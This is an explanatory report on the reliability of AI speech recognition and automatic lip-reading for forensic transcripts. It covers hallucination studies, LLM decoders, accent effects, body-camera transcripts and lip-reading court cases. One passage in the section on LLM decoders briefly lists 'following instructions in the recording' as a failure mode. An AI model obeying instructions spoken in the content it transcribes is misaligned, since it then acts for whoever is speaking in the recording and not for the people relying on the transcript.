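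Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, while correctly transcribed speech stays much the same. The researchers looked for segments whose transcripts from two runs differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. They checked these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187, or 1.4% of all segments. Whisper often transcribed the real sentence well and then added to it. For example, after a speaker described the rescue of a father and a cat, it added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

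The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with hallucinations over the two runs, and the researchers judged 38% of these transcripts harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes; 13% contained invented names, relationships or illnesses; and 8% contained false authority, such as made-up web links. Some transcripts fell into more than one group.

Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Pauses are one likely reason, since on average 41% of a segment contained no speech in the aphasia group, against 15% in the comparison group. In a statistical model that controlled for age, sex, education and other factors, this share had a coefficient of 0.951, so an increase from 15% to 41% would multiply the odds of a hallucination by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or about 1.28. This effect is modest, but it could matter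 in interviews and covert recordings with long silences.

The method missed any hallucination that was identical in both runs, so 1.4% is probably too low for that version of Whisper. OpenAI then improved the service, and in December 2023 only 12 of the 187 segments still produced hallucinations. A random sample of 250 segments produced one new hallucination.

Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable hallucinations. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had picked those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show whether the other services failed on different audio.

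### Progress since 2023

Later evidence shows that systems from companies other than OpenAI also hallucinate. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński et al., 2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's Whisper and three Nvidia recognisers on company earnings calls. The researchers selected 3,611 clips on which the systems disagreed strongly. Paid annotators marked hallucinations in 21–44% of the transcripts, depending on the system. Rates in ordinary use would be far lower because the researchers chose hard clips. They had discarded clips that the original transcribers tagged as inaudible, but still could not clearly make out the words in 14% of their examples.

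Many of the hallucinations were short. On average, a system's ten most frequent phrases accounted for 55% of its hallucinations, and "okay" and "yeah" appeared in the output of all seven systems. An extra "yeah" does little harm in an earnings call, but in a police interview it could read as a suspect answering yes to an officer's question. Software did not detect hallucinations reliably. The best detector for Whisper large-v3 caught 58.5% of the transcripts with hallucinations, and only 53.9% of the transcripts it flagged contained any.

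Developers have made more progress in reducing hallucinations on audio without speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports reducing them by over 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted signals inside Whisper large-v3 while it ran. This lowered the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy.

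A model that writes less text for non-speech sounds may also omit real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. The model wrote words for only 9.3% of the clips of non-speech sounds, but it recovered only 41.1% of the test phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or sound was repeated. A legal transcript from such a model would contain fewer hallucinated words but more unmarked omissions.

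Zolkepli then trained large-v3 on non-speech audio and synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real-world clips without a voice, and its WER on clean English rose from 3.5% to 4.1%. All these remedies concern when the model should write nothing. If the speech in a clip could be either "gum" or "gun", the model will still write one of them.

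### Large language models as decoders

Many newer recognisers replace the decoder with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, which has already learned from vast amounts of text. According to *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026), if the encoder passes on too little information about the sound, the LLM may fill the gap with plausible text that the recording does not fully support.

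After an Indiana appeal court blamed generative AI for errors in a trial transcript, *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, replied that the language models in speech recognition are "not really being used generatively". This describes the older systems well, since their language models ranked words that the sound models had proposed. It is less accurate for newer designs, in which an LLM decoder writes text token by token, much as a chatbot does, with the audio as part of its input.

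*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine recognisers on damaged recordings. The harshest test silenced 30% of the audio in about 26,000 short recordings of Americans reading set sentences.

| Recogniser | Decoder | WER | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | Learned from transcripts | 57.8% | 51,797 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 36.8% | 10,365 |
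| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | LLM | 33.9% | 1,353 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | LLM | 35.8% | 4,552 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | LLM | 38.4% | 10,187 |

The LLM-based systems added no more words than Whisper-large-v3, and Qwen3 added far fewer. Ginjala and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how heavily each system compresses the audio before it reaches the decoder. Granite compresses the audio most and, like Whisper, often got stuck repeating a phrase. However, the systems had different training data, and a count of added words misses cases where a recogniser replaced a silenced word with a plausible alternative.

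Recognisers without an LLM also make fluent mistakes. On undamaged audio, Whisper-large-v3 turned an Indian-accented speaker's "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". By contrast, Wav2Vec2, a recogniser with no language model, produced mostly phonetic garble when audio was missing. Similarly, in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled the last stage of the encoder in two recognisers without LLMs, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent invention. Language knowledge therefore seems to make errors more readable, and a reader is less likely to question a readable error.

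The experiment by Sailor and colleagues did not show that LLMs are consistently less faithful to the sound. For Audio Flamingo Next, a general-purpose LLM that accepts speech, 33% of the correct words depended little on their own audio, the lowest share in the experiment. The share was 36% for Whisper and highest, at 49%, for MERaLiON-3, another LLM-based system.

LLM decoders introduce some failures of their own. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists translating speech instead of transcribing it, following instructions in the recording, repeating phrases and dropping long passages. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four existing LLM-based recognisers wrote text for 25–36% of audio files that contained only noise. The rate was 4.5% for a new model trained to estimate how uncertain the signal was.

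The better LLM-based recognisers are more accurate than Whisper on damaged audio and invent less, so this evidence does not support the general claim that LLM-based recognisers write more fluent but less faithful text. Their remaining errors may be harder to spot, but none of these experiments tested whether readers notice them.

### Correcting a transcript with a language model

The case against LLMs is stronger when they correct a transcript without access to the audio. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which transcribed three sets of recordings and then corrected its own drafts. With only the text, it introduced errors into 13–32% of the transcripts that had been right, compared with 1–3% when it also had the audio. The prompts differed between the two conditions, so the audio may not explain the whole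 gap. Voxtral, an open model that rarely changed anything, did not show this pattern.

Correction can still lower the overall error rate. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), GPT-4o reduced a Mandarin recogniser's error rate from 5.17% to 4.06%. The improvement came from fewer substitutions, but omissions and additions each at least doubled from very low levels.

A text-only corrector can repair a misspelt name or an ungrammatical phrase but, like audio enhancement, it cannot add evidence about an unclear word. If the recogniser correctly wrote "gum" in a conversation about weapons, the corrector may well change it to "gun".

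An LLM that corrects a transcript by choosing among the recogniser's five best candidates can only return a wording that the recogniser proposed. If the LLM may rewrite freely, it can produce a sentence that was in none of the candidates, and nobody can trace the change unless the system keeps the uncorrected text.

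## Measured errors on speech like that used in evidence

Harrington and colleagues tested a recogniser on clear recordings of everyday speech by thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each extract contained only one voice. Police interviews and covert recordings are usually harder to transcribe, so the recogniser would probably make more errors on much recorded evidence.

### Errors that read well

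The linguists compared CrisperWhisper's output with their own corrected transcripts. They counted 1,341 errors, which affected about 10% of the content. Substitutions made up 59% of the errors, omissions 37% and additions 4%.

Most of the additions were small words that tidied the speaker's grammar, such as "for a long time" where he had said "for long time". Only one addition, a fifteen-word utterance that the recogniser printed twice, resembled a hallucination. Omissions were sometimes much longer, and in one place the recogniser skipped eleven seconds of speech, or about 50 words.

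For each substitution, the linguists judged whether the original meaning was preserved, whether the wrong words made sense in context, and how similar they sounded to the correct ones.

| What the speaker said | What the recogniser wrote | Makes sense in context? |
|---|---|---|
| I did look at that | I didn't look at that | Yes |
| When's he coming? | When did you come in? | Yes |
| It's just where you live | It's just the way you live | Yes |
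| You support Leicester | You sport less time | No |

The meaning changed in 88.5% of substitutions, though this figure includes slight changes, such as "I don't know that" for "I didn't know that". About half of all substitutions (50.6%) made sense in context, and about two-thirds sounded at least somewhat like the original words.

The most worrying substitutions changed the meaning but made sense and sounded similar to what was said. They made up 26.5% of all substitutions, or roughly 210 of about 790 (59% of 1,341), in little more than an hour of speech. Someone reading the transcript would have no reason to question them, and someone checking it against the audio would hear something close to the printed words.

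Many errors affected words that identify people and places. In 17 cases the recogniser swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, for example writing "both of you" for "both of us". It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16, but its errors included "Baffin", "Brazil" and "profile". Even the best of the 13 transcripts had two wrong place names. An investigator who finds a name correct on one page therefore cannot assume it is correct on the next.

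The percentages depend on judgements that other linguists might make differently. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, an earlier abstract by the same team, reported that 32.4% of substitutions changed the meaning but made sense, and that 63.4% of those sounded similar. Multiplying the two gives 20.5% of all substitutions, compared with 26.5% in the later paper. The abstract counted only a "considerable" change in meaning, which may explain much of the difference. By either figure, at least a fifth of substitutions would be hard to spot.

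The study has other limits. It tested one recogniser, which its developers have since updated, on a small group of young men who were chatting rather than answering police questions. The linguists did not systematically judge how omissions and additions affected the meaning, although they noticed that the recogniser turned "York" into "New York".

### Passages that the linguists could not make out

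The 10% figure also excludes the 69 passages that the linguists could not reliably interpret, which are the most relevant to irreducible ambiguity. CrisperWhisper produced words for 57 of them (83%) and omitted the other 12 without marking the gaps.

Some of the 57 wordings may be right, but nobody can tell from the recordings, and nothing in the transcripts distinguishes these passages from the rest. A better recogniser could score perfectly, with none of the 1,341 counted errors, and still print a guess for each of the 69 passages.

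Software can learn to mark unintelligible speech if its training transcripts mark it. In *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*, Field, Verma and colleagues (2023) used body-worn camera footage of 1,040 traffic stops by one US police department. Human transcribers typed "[unintelligible]" wherever they could not make out the words. In one test passage, the human transcript had "Yeah", an unintelligible stretch, and then "expired like la– December". The standard version of Whisper produced "The fire started in December." After further training on the department's transcripts, the model marked the unclear stretch as unintelligible and transcribed the words after it as "expired like December".

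The retrained model did not do this consistently. It wrote "It's going to be a bad traffic" for a passage the human had found entirely unintelligible, and elsewhere it marked as unintelligible some words that the human had transcribed. Field and colleagues also warn that the extra training made invented text harder to spot, because it now sounded like things people say at a traffic stop.

### Benchmark scores and poor audio

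Buyers of transcription software are more likely to see scores from standard test sets, such as those on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a popular public ranking of speech recognisers. On 25 November 2026, its top systems had a word error rate (WER) of around 4.4%, according to Harrington and colleagues. The best system had a WER of about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. In 2005, leading systems got 20–30% of words wrong.

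An average across test sets can hide how much error rates vary with the type of speech. Hugging Face's *Orze ASR 3Way*, a developer's page for a system that combines three recognisers, lists a mean WER of 3.81% using the leaderboard's official scoring program. The system's WER was 1.02% on the clearer of two sets of audiobook recordings but 6.93% on meetings. Few criminal cases depend on recordings of someone reading a book aloud, but the mean gives each of the seven test sets equal weight, so the two audiobook sets together count for twice as much as the meetings.

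For clear speech, the leaderboard's scores for spontaneous conversation are a fair guide to the error rate for a typical speaker. Error rates for nine of the thirteen men in the York study were between 6% and 8.5%, within the leaderboard's range. The scores are much less informative about recordings made at a distance, with several people talking over noise.

Debbie Loakes, a phonetician at the University of Melbourne, tested recognisers on a recording of this kind in *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role in the Transcription* (2022). The recording was 44 seconds of a band rehearsal that one of the musicians had streamed from an iPhone. A woman and three men spoke 116 words between songs, sometimes at the same time and at varying distances from the phone. Loakes could establish the correct wording because she had the video and checked the transcript with one of the speakers.

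One service returned an error message instead of a transcript. Another, Descript, produced only "yes", "yeah" and "okay", and it wrote "yes" where the correct word was "yeah". Yet Descript correctly transcribed about nine words in ten of a short, clear greeting that an Irish woman had recorded on an iPhone.

Loakes also tried forced alignment, in which software estimates when each word in an existing transcript occurs in the audio. Although she supplied a correct transcript, the software placed the phrase "from the top" over drumming and laughter. In court, a transcript with a time beside every word can look as though software has checked it against the audio. But the software would also assign times to a wrong transcript, because it places the words it is given without testing whether they were spoken.

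Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, repeated the test with eight services, several of them in more than one version. Whisper did best. In June 2023 it transcribed about 80 words, 58 of them correctly, so half of the 116 spoken words were missing or wrong. In March it had transcribed only 21 words, all spoken by the woman. All 21 were correct, so checking each one against the audio would have found no mistakes, even though the transcript omitted everything the three men said.

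Other services produced fluent nonsense. When a speaker asked, "You gonna give us a hand signal or tell us what you do?", Sonix transcribed it as "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" It had, however, warned that the audio might lead to low accuracy. Google's service rejected the file, which counts as a failure on a benchmark but may be the safest response to a recording this poor.

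The result also depended on details that a court would seldom hear about. In August 2023 Whisper correctly transcribed "another big drum fill" from an uncompressed WAV file, but produced "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" from an MP3 of the same recording. Amazon's Australian English model produced only "Wait. What" for the whole clip, although the speakers were Australian. Its American model produced more text, but much of it was wrong.

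Forty human transcribers also worked on a section of the rehearsal recording, and the best eleven got between 50% and 62% of it right. Whisper's best result was at the lower end of that range, though the extracts differed. Even these eleven people missed at least 38% of the words, which suggests that the sound alone may not have been enough to determine what was said in parts of the conversation, which Loakes could determine because she had further evidence.

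Harrington, Robbie Love and David Wright ran a test in 2022 that removed most of this doubt. They used the restaurant conversation that eight professional transcribers had worded so differently, but chose only 18 utterances whose content they were certain of. Loakes reports that Microsoft's system did best of the twelve commercial systems tested, matching 70% of the reference transcript, and Sonix did worst, matching 13.9%. One system turned "chicken tikka masala" into "she can take". Because the researchers were certain of what was said, these were model errors, but the test doesn't show what the systems wrote for the rest of the conversation.

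These tests are now three or more years old, and recognisers have improved a great deal. Descript transcribed three words of the rehearsal recording at first and 57 after a single upgrade, although only about half of the 57 were correct. The 50% figure therefore does not measure the error rate of a current system on a covert recording. Poor sound still causes many errors. In the 2026 experiment that silenced 30% of the audio in short recordings, even the best of the large recognisers described earlier got about a third of the words wrong.

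### Body-worn cameras and who said what

*AI vs. human transcription* (Reid, Abeyta, Piza and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-edited transcripts of 176 body-worn camera videos from a large US police department, covering 73 incidents and about 23 hours. By several measures of text similarity, the AI captured much of the same wording as the human editors. It was noticeably worse at identifying the speakers and matching them to their words, especially in complicated encounters with several people.

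Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026) reports that the software struggled most when speakers switched turns. The article also describes a case in Heber City, Utah, where a camera picked up dialogue from the film *The Princess and the Frog*. Software treated the film as part of the encounter and produced a draft report in which an officer turned into a frog. Readers were unlikely to believe that, but a threat shouted on a television could be transcribed as the words of someone in the room.

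Reid and colleagues conclude that AI transcripts are suitable for searching and describing large collections of footage, but should not replace human transcripts where it matters who spoke. Their comparison is probably better at revealing errors in identifying speakers than errors in hard-to-hear words. If the editor and the software both wrote "gun" for an unclear word, the match would count as a success in a similarity score.

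In their traffic-stop study, Field and colleagues tested recognisers on 634 utterances from 20 stops and found much higher error rates for members of the public than for officers in the same videos. The retrained Whisper model had a WER of 12–13% for officers and 44–49% for the public. Without the retraining, the rates were about 19–23% and 67–75%. The officer wears the microphone, while the driver sits farther away and often says only a few words at a time. Human transcribers also marked much of the public's speech as unintelligible, so part of the gap probably reflects ambiguity that no software could remove.

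Humans had marked the start and end of each utterance for that test. When software also had to find the officers' speech, the WER for officers rose from 12.8% to 31.5%, so this step added more errors than recognising the words did. The software often mistook other people near the camera for the officer.

The table compares these results with the benchmarks. The recognisers date from different years and the testers did not all count errors in the same way, so only large differences mean much.

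| Speech | Recogniser | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clearer set | Orze ASR 3Way | 1.0% |
| Meetings | Orze ASR 3Way | 6.9% |
| Thirteen men from Bradford and Leicester | CrisperWhisper | 9.9% |
| Police officers at traffic stops | Whisper, retrained (2023) | 12–13% |
| Members of the public at the same stops | Whisper, retrained (2023) | 44–49% |
| Band rehearsal | Whisper (June 2023) | 50% |

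### Accent, ethnicity and individual voice

Speech recognisers tend to do worse on accents that are scarce in their training data. Studies of British English have traced many of these errors to particular sounds. Harrington and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Serditova, Tang and Steffens, which found that most errors on Newcastle English came from its pronunciation, including its vowels and the catch in the throat that replaces some consonants.

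Accent explains only part of the variation in the York recordings. The error rate ranged from 3.06% for a man the linguists call Nihal to 32.39% for one they call Matthew. Wormald and Harrington examined how each man spoke to look for the reasons.

Nihal and Matthew both talked quickly, at 5.7 and 6.0 syllables a second. Nihal still articulated precisely, but Matthew moved his tongue and lips less, so many sounds were weakened or missing, and he often broke off or repeated words. The recogniser got 93% of "uh" and "um" right, but only 30–56% of broken-off and repeated words. No single feature predicted the error rate. Another speaker, Halim, broke off or repeated words about as often as Matthew, but the recogniser made far fewer errors on his speech.

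Wormald and Harrington regard Matthew's speech as close to the limit of what a recogniser can reasonably handle, but the linguists still produced a reference transcript of most of it. The errors they counted were therefore model errors, which a patient listener could correct.

Jake, a Bradford man with the second-highest number of errors, fits the usual account of accent better. He used local vowels and reduced "the" to a barely audible sound, as many people in West Yorkshire do. That sound is good evidence for "the" when Jake makes it but would be poor evidence from a Londoner. In likelihood-ratio terms, the probability of the signal under each reading depends on who is speaking, and a recogniser trained on little West Yorkshire speech will estimate it badly.

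The recogniser did better for the nine speakers from Punjabi families than for the four from white British families. Three of those four, Matthew, Jake and Andy, articulated loosely, so the result does not show that the recogniser favours Punjabi English. In a test this small, a few voices can create or hide a difference between groups. Field and colleagues found no significant difference by race or gender in the traffic stops they studied, but cautioned that one unusually bad recording could have skewed those comparisons.

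In 2020, Koenecke, who later led the study of Whisper's hallucinations, and colleagues found larger differences when they tested five widely used recognisers. Loakes reports that the average WER was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Those systems are long out of date, so the figures cannot be applied to current ones, but they showed that an acceptable average could hide a serious failure for one group.

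In a 2023 test of three commercial systems, Harrington found more errors for speakers of West Yorkshire English than for speakers of Standard Southern British English, the accent often associated with educated speakers in the south of England. The systems mostly left words out for the southern speakers, but for the Yorkshire speakers they mostly wrote the wrong words, such as "I had a bit of Giza" for "I had a bit of dessert".

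Error rates also vary among speakers with the same accent. Also in 2023, Harrington and Vincent Hughes ran Amazon's recogniser on clear recordings of 99 speakers with the same southern accent. Loakes reports that error rates ranged from 11.2% to 33%, with a mean of 20%. Of the features Harrington and Hughes measured, only speaking rate predicted the errors. A supplier that tests its product on each regional accent would therefore still not know how well it will perform for a particular suspect.

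### What unequal accuracy means for a defendant

If a defendant spoke 5,000 words in a police interview, the transcript would contain about 150 errors at Nihal's error rate and about 1,600 at Matthew's. In the York study as a whole, 59% of errors were substitutions, and 26.5% of those changed the meaning, made sense and sounded similar, which is roughly 16% of all errors. If that share held for both men, Nihal's transcript would have about 24 such errors and Matthew's about 250. The true shares may differ, since a fluent speaker and a hesitant one are unlikely to produce the same mix of errors. In either case, the supplier could accurately tell the court that its product is about 90% accurate on average.

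Errors on dialect can also change what a defendant appears to admit or deny. One man in the York study said "I were like", broke off, then said "just messing about". The recogniser wrote "I don't like just messing about", replacing the non-standard "were" with the standard but negative "don't". In an interview about an assault, "just messing about" might be the suspect's whole explanation.

A transcript of body-worn video may report an officer's question accurately and the answer badly. A reader who sees that the officer's words are right may then trust the rest of the transcript. Short answers are especially vulnerable, because losing "no" or "I never" removes the entire reply and leaves little context to show that something is missing.

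These errors can help the defence as well as harm it. The mistranscribed question in *Smith* helped the defendant until the judge played the recording. But a recogniser that often mistranscribes a person's speech will introduce more errors of both kinds into that person's account, and someone has to find them. Harrington and colleagues missed several errors during their first rounds of correction. To get a transcript as accurate as other defendants get, a defendant whose speech the software handles badly therefore needs more of a lawyer's time, access to the audio, and perhaps a listener who knows the accent.

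Evidence that a system performs worse on a defendant's accent is a reason to check the transcript closely, but it cannot show that any particular word is wrong. If the recording is clear enough, a competent listener can check the word by playing it. The court cannot do this when lawyers read extracts aloud without playing the recording, as they commonly do in England and Wales. If the recording is unclear, a listener who knows the accent may rule out some readings that other listeners would accept, but still be unable to choose between the rest.

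## Lip-reading by people and by machines

Much surveillance video has no sound, so investigators who want to know what people said must rely on lip-reading. A few specialists, many of them deaf, lip-read such footage for police and lawyers. Software can attempt it too, a task researchers call visual speech recognition. Lip movements carry less information than sound, so a lip-read transcript depends more on expectations about what people are likely to say.

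### Sounds that look alike

The lips close in the same way for "b", "p" and "m". A speaker distinguishes "b" from "p" mainly with the vocal cords, which are hidden in the throat. To make "m", the speaker also lets air out through the nose, which is just as hard to see. Most tongue movements are hidden too.

Phonemes are the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. A viseme is a group of phonemes that look much the same on the face. Only about a quarter of the 44 English phonemes are visually distinct, according to Hill, in *The reliability of speechreading as forensic evidence*. There is no single agreed list of visemes. Jain and Harte (2026), in *The Lipreading Gap*, use a Microsoft scheme with 21 groups, including these:

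| Sounds in one group | Hidden difference |
|---|---|
| p, b, m | Vocal cords, air through the nose |
| f, v | Vocal cords |
| s, z | Vocal cords |
| k, g, ng | Vocal cords, air through the nose |
| t, d, n, and "th" as in "think" | Vocal cords, air through the nose, much of the tongue |
| The vowels in "cat" and "cut" | Small changes inside the mouth |

Homophenes are words that look the same on the lips, such as "pat", "bat" and "mat". Silent video could help distinguish "gum" from "gun", but in the Microsoft scheme "gun" has the same visemes as "cut", "gut" and "can".

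Suppose a man on silent video says, "My hopes die slowly." Three words fit the first mouth movement ("my", "buy" and "pie"), two fit the second ("hopes" and "homes"), four fit the third ("die", "tie", "nigh" and "thigh"), and only "slowly" fits the last. Words that also sound the same, such as "buy" and "by", count once. The number of possible readings is:

3 × 2 × 4 × 1 = 24

Grammar rules out most of them, such as "pie homes nigh slowly". "My homes die slowly" is grammatical, and a lip-reader would reject it only because people seldom talk about homes dying. If the man ran a failing property business, the choice would be harder. The number of readings also grows quickly with length. Twelve words with the same pattern of look-alikes would allow 24³, or 13,824, readings.

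If two words look exactly alike, the video is equally probable under either reading, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A lip-reader who is 90% sure of "gun" rather than "cut" before watching should still be 90% sure afterwards, however many times they replay the video. Some words that look alike differ slightly in timing, so the ratio may not be exactly 1, but a small difference would barely change a strong expectation.

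The example also assumes that the lip-reader identifies every viseme correctly and knows where each word ends. In the data Jain and Harte used, 410 native English speakers watched silent clips of single words. They correctly identified the group "p, b, m" 73% of the time but the group "k, g, ng" only 33% of the time. On average they got 17% of the words right, and one person shown "acupuncture" guessed "ammunition".

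Practised lip-readers do better, though their scores vary widely. Hill cites a study from 2000 in which deaf participants averaged 44% and hearing participants 21%. The best in each group scored 75%. A witness's deafness therefore doesn't establish that they lip-read well, and Hill points out that there is no official test of forensic lip-reading.

### How an automatic lip-reader works

The software finds the speaker's face and follows it from frame to frame. It then cuts out the area around the mouth and resizes it to a standard square, usually 96 pixels on each side. Jain and Harte's systems process 25 of these pictures a second, or one every 40 milliseconds.

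A visual encoder then turns the pictures into numerical vectors, as a speech recogniser's encoder does with sound. AV-HuBERT, a widely used encoder, was trained first on 1,759 hours of video without transcripts, then on 433 hours with transcripts. A decoder turns the vectors into text and normally outputs only the highest-scoring sentence. As in speech recognition, some newer systems use an LLM as the decoder.

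*Phoneme-Level Visual Speech Recognition via Point-Visual Fusion and Language Model Reconstruction* (2025) describes a system that first predicts a string of phonemes from the video, then uses a language model to reconstruct the words from that string. The researchers found that larger language models consistently gave lower word error rates.

To test how well words can be predicted from language patterns alone, Jain and Harte built a program that used no video. They gave it the first three phonemes of each word, and it picked the most likely word based on patterns in the training text. It got 41% of the words right, compared with 35% for the best automatic lip-reader, Auto-AVSR-Large, and 17% for the human participants.

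The experiment shows that a few correctly identified sounds and a knowledge of English can produce a convincing word. It does not show that the automatic systems fail to use mouth movements, because the text-only program had a large advantage: its three phonemes were always correct, while a lip-reader has to work them out. Without using mouth movements, Auto-AVSR-Large would have had no basis for giving different answers to different clips of single words.

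Jain and Harte also found that how often a word appeared in the training text predicted the systems' errors better than how hard the word was for people to lip-read, with average correlations of 0.35 and 0.22 (1 would be perfect). Both are modest, so much of the variation remains unexplained. The pattern is still worrying for criminal investigations, where the important words may be uncommon ones such as surnames, street names or slang for drugs.

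The weakest system in the test, VSP-LLM, uses an LLM as its decoder. It often output a phrase when the speaker had said one word, such as "you are not alone" for "gondola". The systems were trained on continuous speech, so single words were an unusually hard test for them. But a surveillance camera may also record only a word or two before the speaker turns away.

### Error rates on standard test sets

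Researchers usually test automatic lip-readers on LRS2 (BBC television clips) and LRS3 (TED talks). WildVSR is a harder set of YouTube videos with more varied speakers and recording conditions. In *From Hype to Insight*, Jain and Harte (2025) trained several systems to find out what an LLM decoder adds. The table compares the word error rates (WER) of their systems with those of others, including the one in *GLip* (2025).

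| System | BBC television | TED talks | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT, ordinary decoder | 26.6% | 28.3% | 47.9% |
| AV-HuBERT, LLM decoder | 23.1% | 24.7% | 47.0% |
| Auto-AVSR, about 3,450 hours of training video | not given | 19.1% | 38.6% |
| GLip | 28.1% | 30.1% | not given |

By 2026 the best systems had a WER below 17% on the TED talks, so they got about one word in six wrong even on well-lit video of people speaking to an audience. Working from audio, the leading speech recognisers described earlier had a WER of 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

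With the same training video, the LLM decoder reduced the WER by 3.6 percentage points on TED talks but by only 0.9 points on YouTube. Changing the LLM made little difference on the TED talks, where four models of similar size were within 1.5 points of one another. Jain and Harte conclude that LLM decoders mainly add knowledge of language and that better visual encoders are needed. A more fluent transcript from a newer product may therefore contain little additional information from the speaker's mouth.

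Some published accuracy figures come from tasks much easier than lip-reading ordinary conversation. Kaur, Rastogi and colleagues (2024), in *Crime Investigation Using Lip Reading*, report 86% accuracy and suggest using their model on silent surveillance video. They trained and tested it on GRID, a set of recordings of sentences that all follow one pattern, such as "place red at C zero again". Four of the six words in each sentence have 4 options each, one is any of 25 letters and one is any of 10 digits, which gives 64,000 possible sentences. Someone who knew the pattern and guessed at random, without any video, would get about 19% of the words right. A suspect's conversation has no such pattern, and most of its words would not appear in GRID.

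### Surveillance video

None of these test sets consists of surveillance footage, so their error rates cannot be applied directly to it. The rise from 24.7% on TED talks to 47.0% on YouTube shows how much performance can fall when speakers and recording conditions change. Street camera footage is likely to be harder to lip-read than either.

A camera that covers a whole room or street may record a mouth only a dozen pixels wide. Software can stretch those pixels to fill a 96-pixel square, but like audio enhancement, this adds no information about what the speaker said.

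Some security systems store few frames per second to save space. At 25 frames a second, a camera records about four frames for each syllable of someone speaking six syllables a second. At five frames a second, it records less than one. The lips can close for a "b" in less than a tenth of a second, so the whole closure could fall between two frames, and the recording would lose even the visible differences between words.

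Cameras are also often mounted high on a wall or pole, while standard test videos mostly show faces from near the front. A slight side view need not reduce accuracy. In *Is automated conversion of video to text a reality?*, Bowden, Cox and colleagues trained and tested an early system at five angles. It recognised an average of 43.5% of visemes at 30 degrees from the front, compared with 39.0% from directly in front and 39.9% in full profile. Accuracy fell significantly when they trained the system at 30 degrees and tested it at other angles. Their cameras were level with speakers who kept their heads fairly still, whereas people on a street turn away, cover their mouths and walk behind one another.

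*Flock Cameras Can Read Your Lips Under The Right Conditions* (Barrientos, 2026) reported in September that AI can already reconstruct words from silent street-camera footage. That is plausible for a close, well-lit face. To judge such a claim, a court would need the error rate on footage with the same mouth size, angle and frame rate as the video in the case.

### The University of East Anglia's comparison with professionals

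Researchers at the University of East Anglia (UEA) began a publicly funded project on automatic lip-reading in 2007, and the Home Office's scientific branch took an interest in it. Bowden and colleagues, from UEA, the University of Surrey and a consultancy, wanted to convert silent video of suspects into text. At first they tried to recognise only preset words, such as place names or digits, spoken by people they had already filmed.

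Researchers tested a lip-reading system on read sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and reported that professional human lip-readers typically got between 0 and 69% of the words right on the same material. Around 2016, Voice of America reported that a University of East Anglia system had reached 60% word accuracy and beaten five of the six professional forensic lip-readers tested. Richard Harvey, who led the work, said that a user would still find "far too many errors".

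The comparison is more informative about the professionals than about the computer, which had only about 1,000 words to choose from. Bowden and colleagues' version had also learned which words tended to follow one another in such sentences. That system is now obsolete. But courts were already hearing from human lip-readers, and because the professionals' accuracy ranged from 0 to 69%, courts could infer little about a witness's accuracy from a professional title.

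Bowden and colleagues also fed their system random numbers in place of measurements of the mouth, to see how much of its accuracy came from the language model. A supplier could run a similar check on a modern product by giving it video that contains no speech. If the product still produces fluent sentences, their fluency is not evidence that it has read anyone's lips.

### Lip-readers in court

The leading English case is *Regina v Luttrell; Regina v Dawson; Regina v Hamberger* (2004), usually shortened to *R v Luttrell*. The prosecution had relied on a lip-reader's transcript of a conversation that police had filmed. The defendants appealed, arguing that the trial court should not have admitted the transcript. The Court of Appeal held that lip-reading is a recognised skill and that a jury may hear such evidence if the judge gives an appropriate warning.

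The court said that a "special warning" is necessary when experience, research or common sense has shown a difficulty with a type of evidence. The judge must tell jurors about the dangers and the need for caution, in terms that suit the case. English judges already gave such warnings about eyewitness identification, voice identification and alleged confessions to cellmates.

Under the ruling, a judge may still exclude lip-reading evidence if the footage is too poor or the lip-reader lacks skill. The judge may also consider whether other facts support the reading, whether information given to the lip-reader could have influenced it, and whether the case depends on one word or on the general meaning of a conversation. A single word may have several homophenes, whereas a long conversation gives more chances to check the reading against known facts.

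The court was less careful to have the witnesses themselves tested. Only four people in the country did this work at the time. The judges described one of them, Jessica Rees, as one of the very best lip-readers, and did not expect future trial judges to allow extensive questioning about her past successes and failures. A year later, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) stopped using her as a witness.

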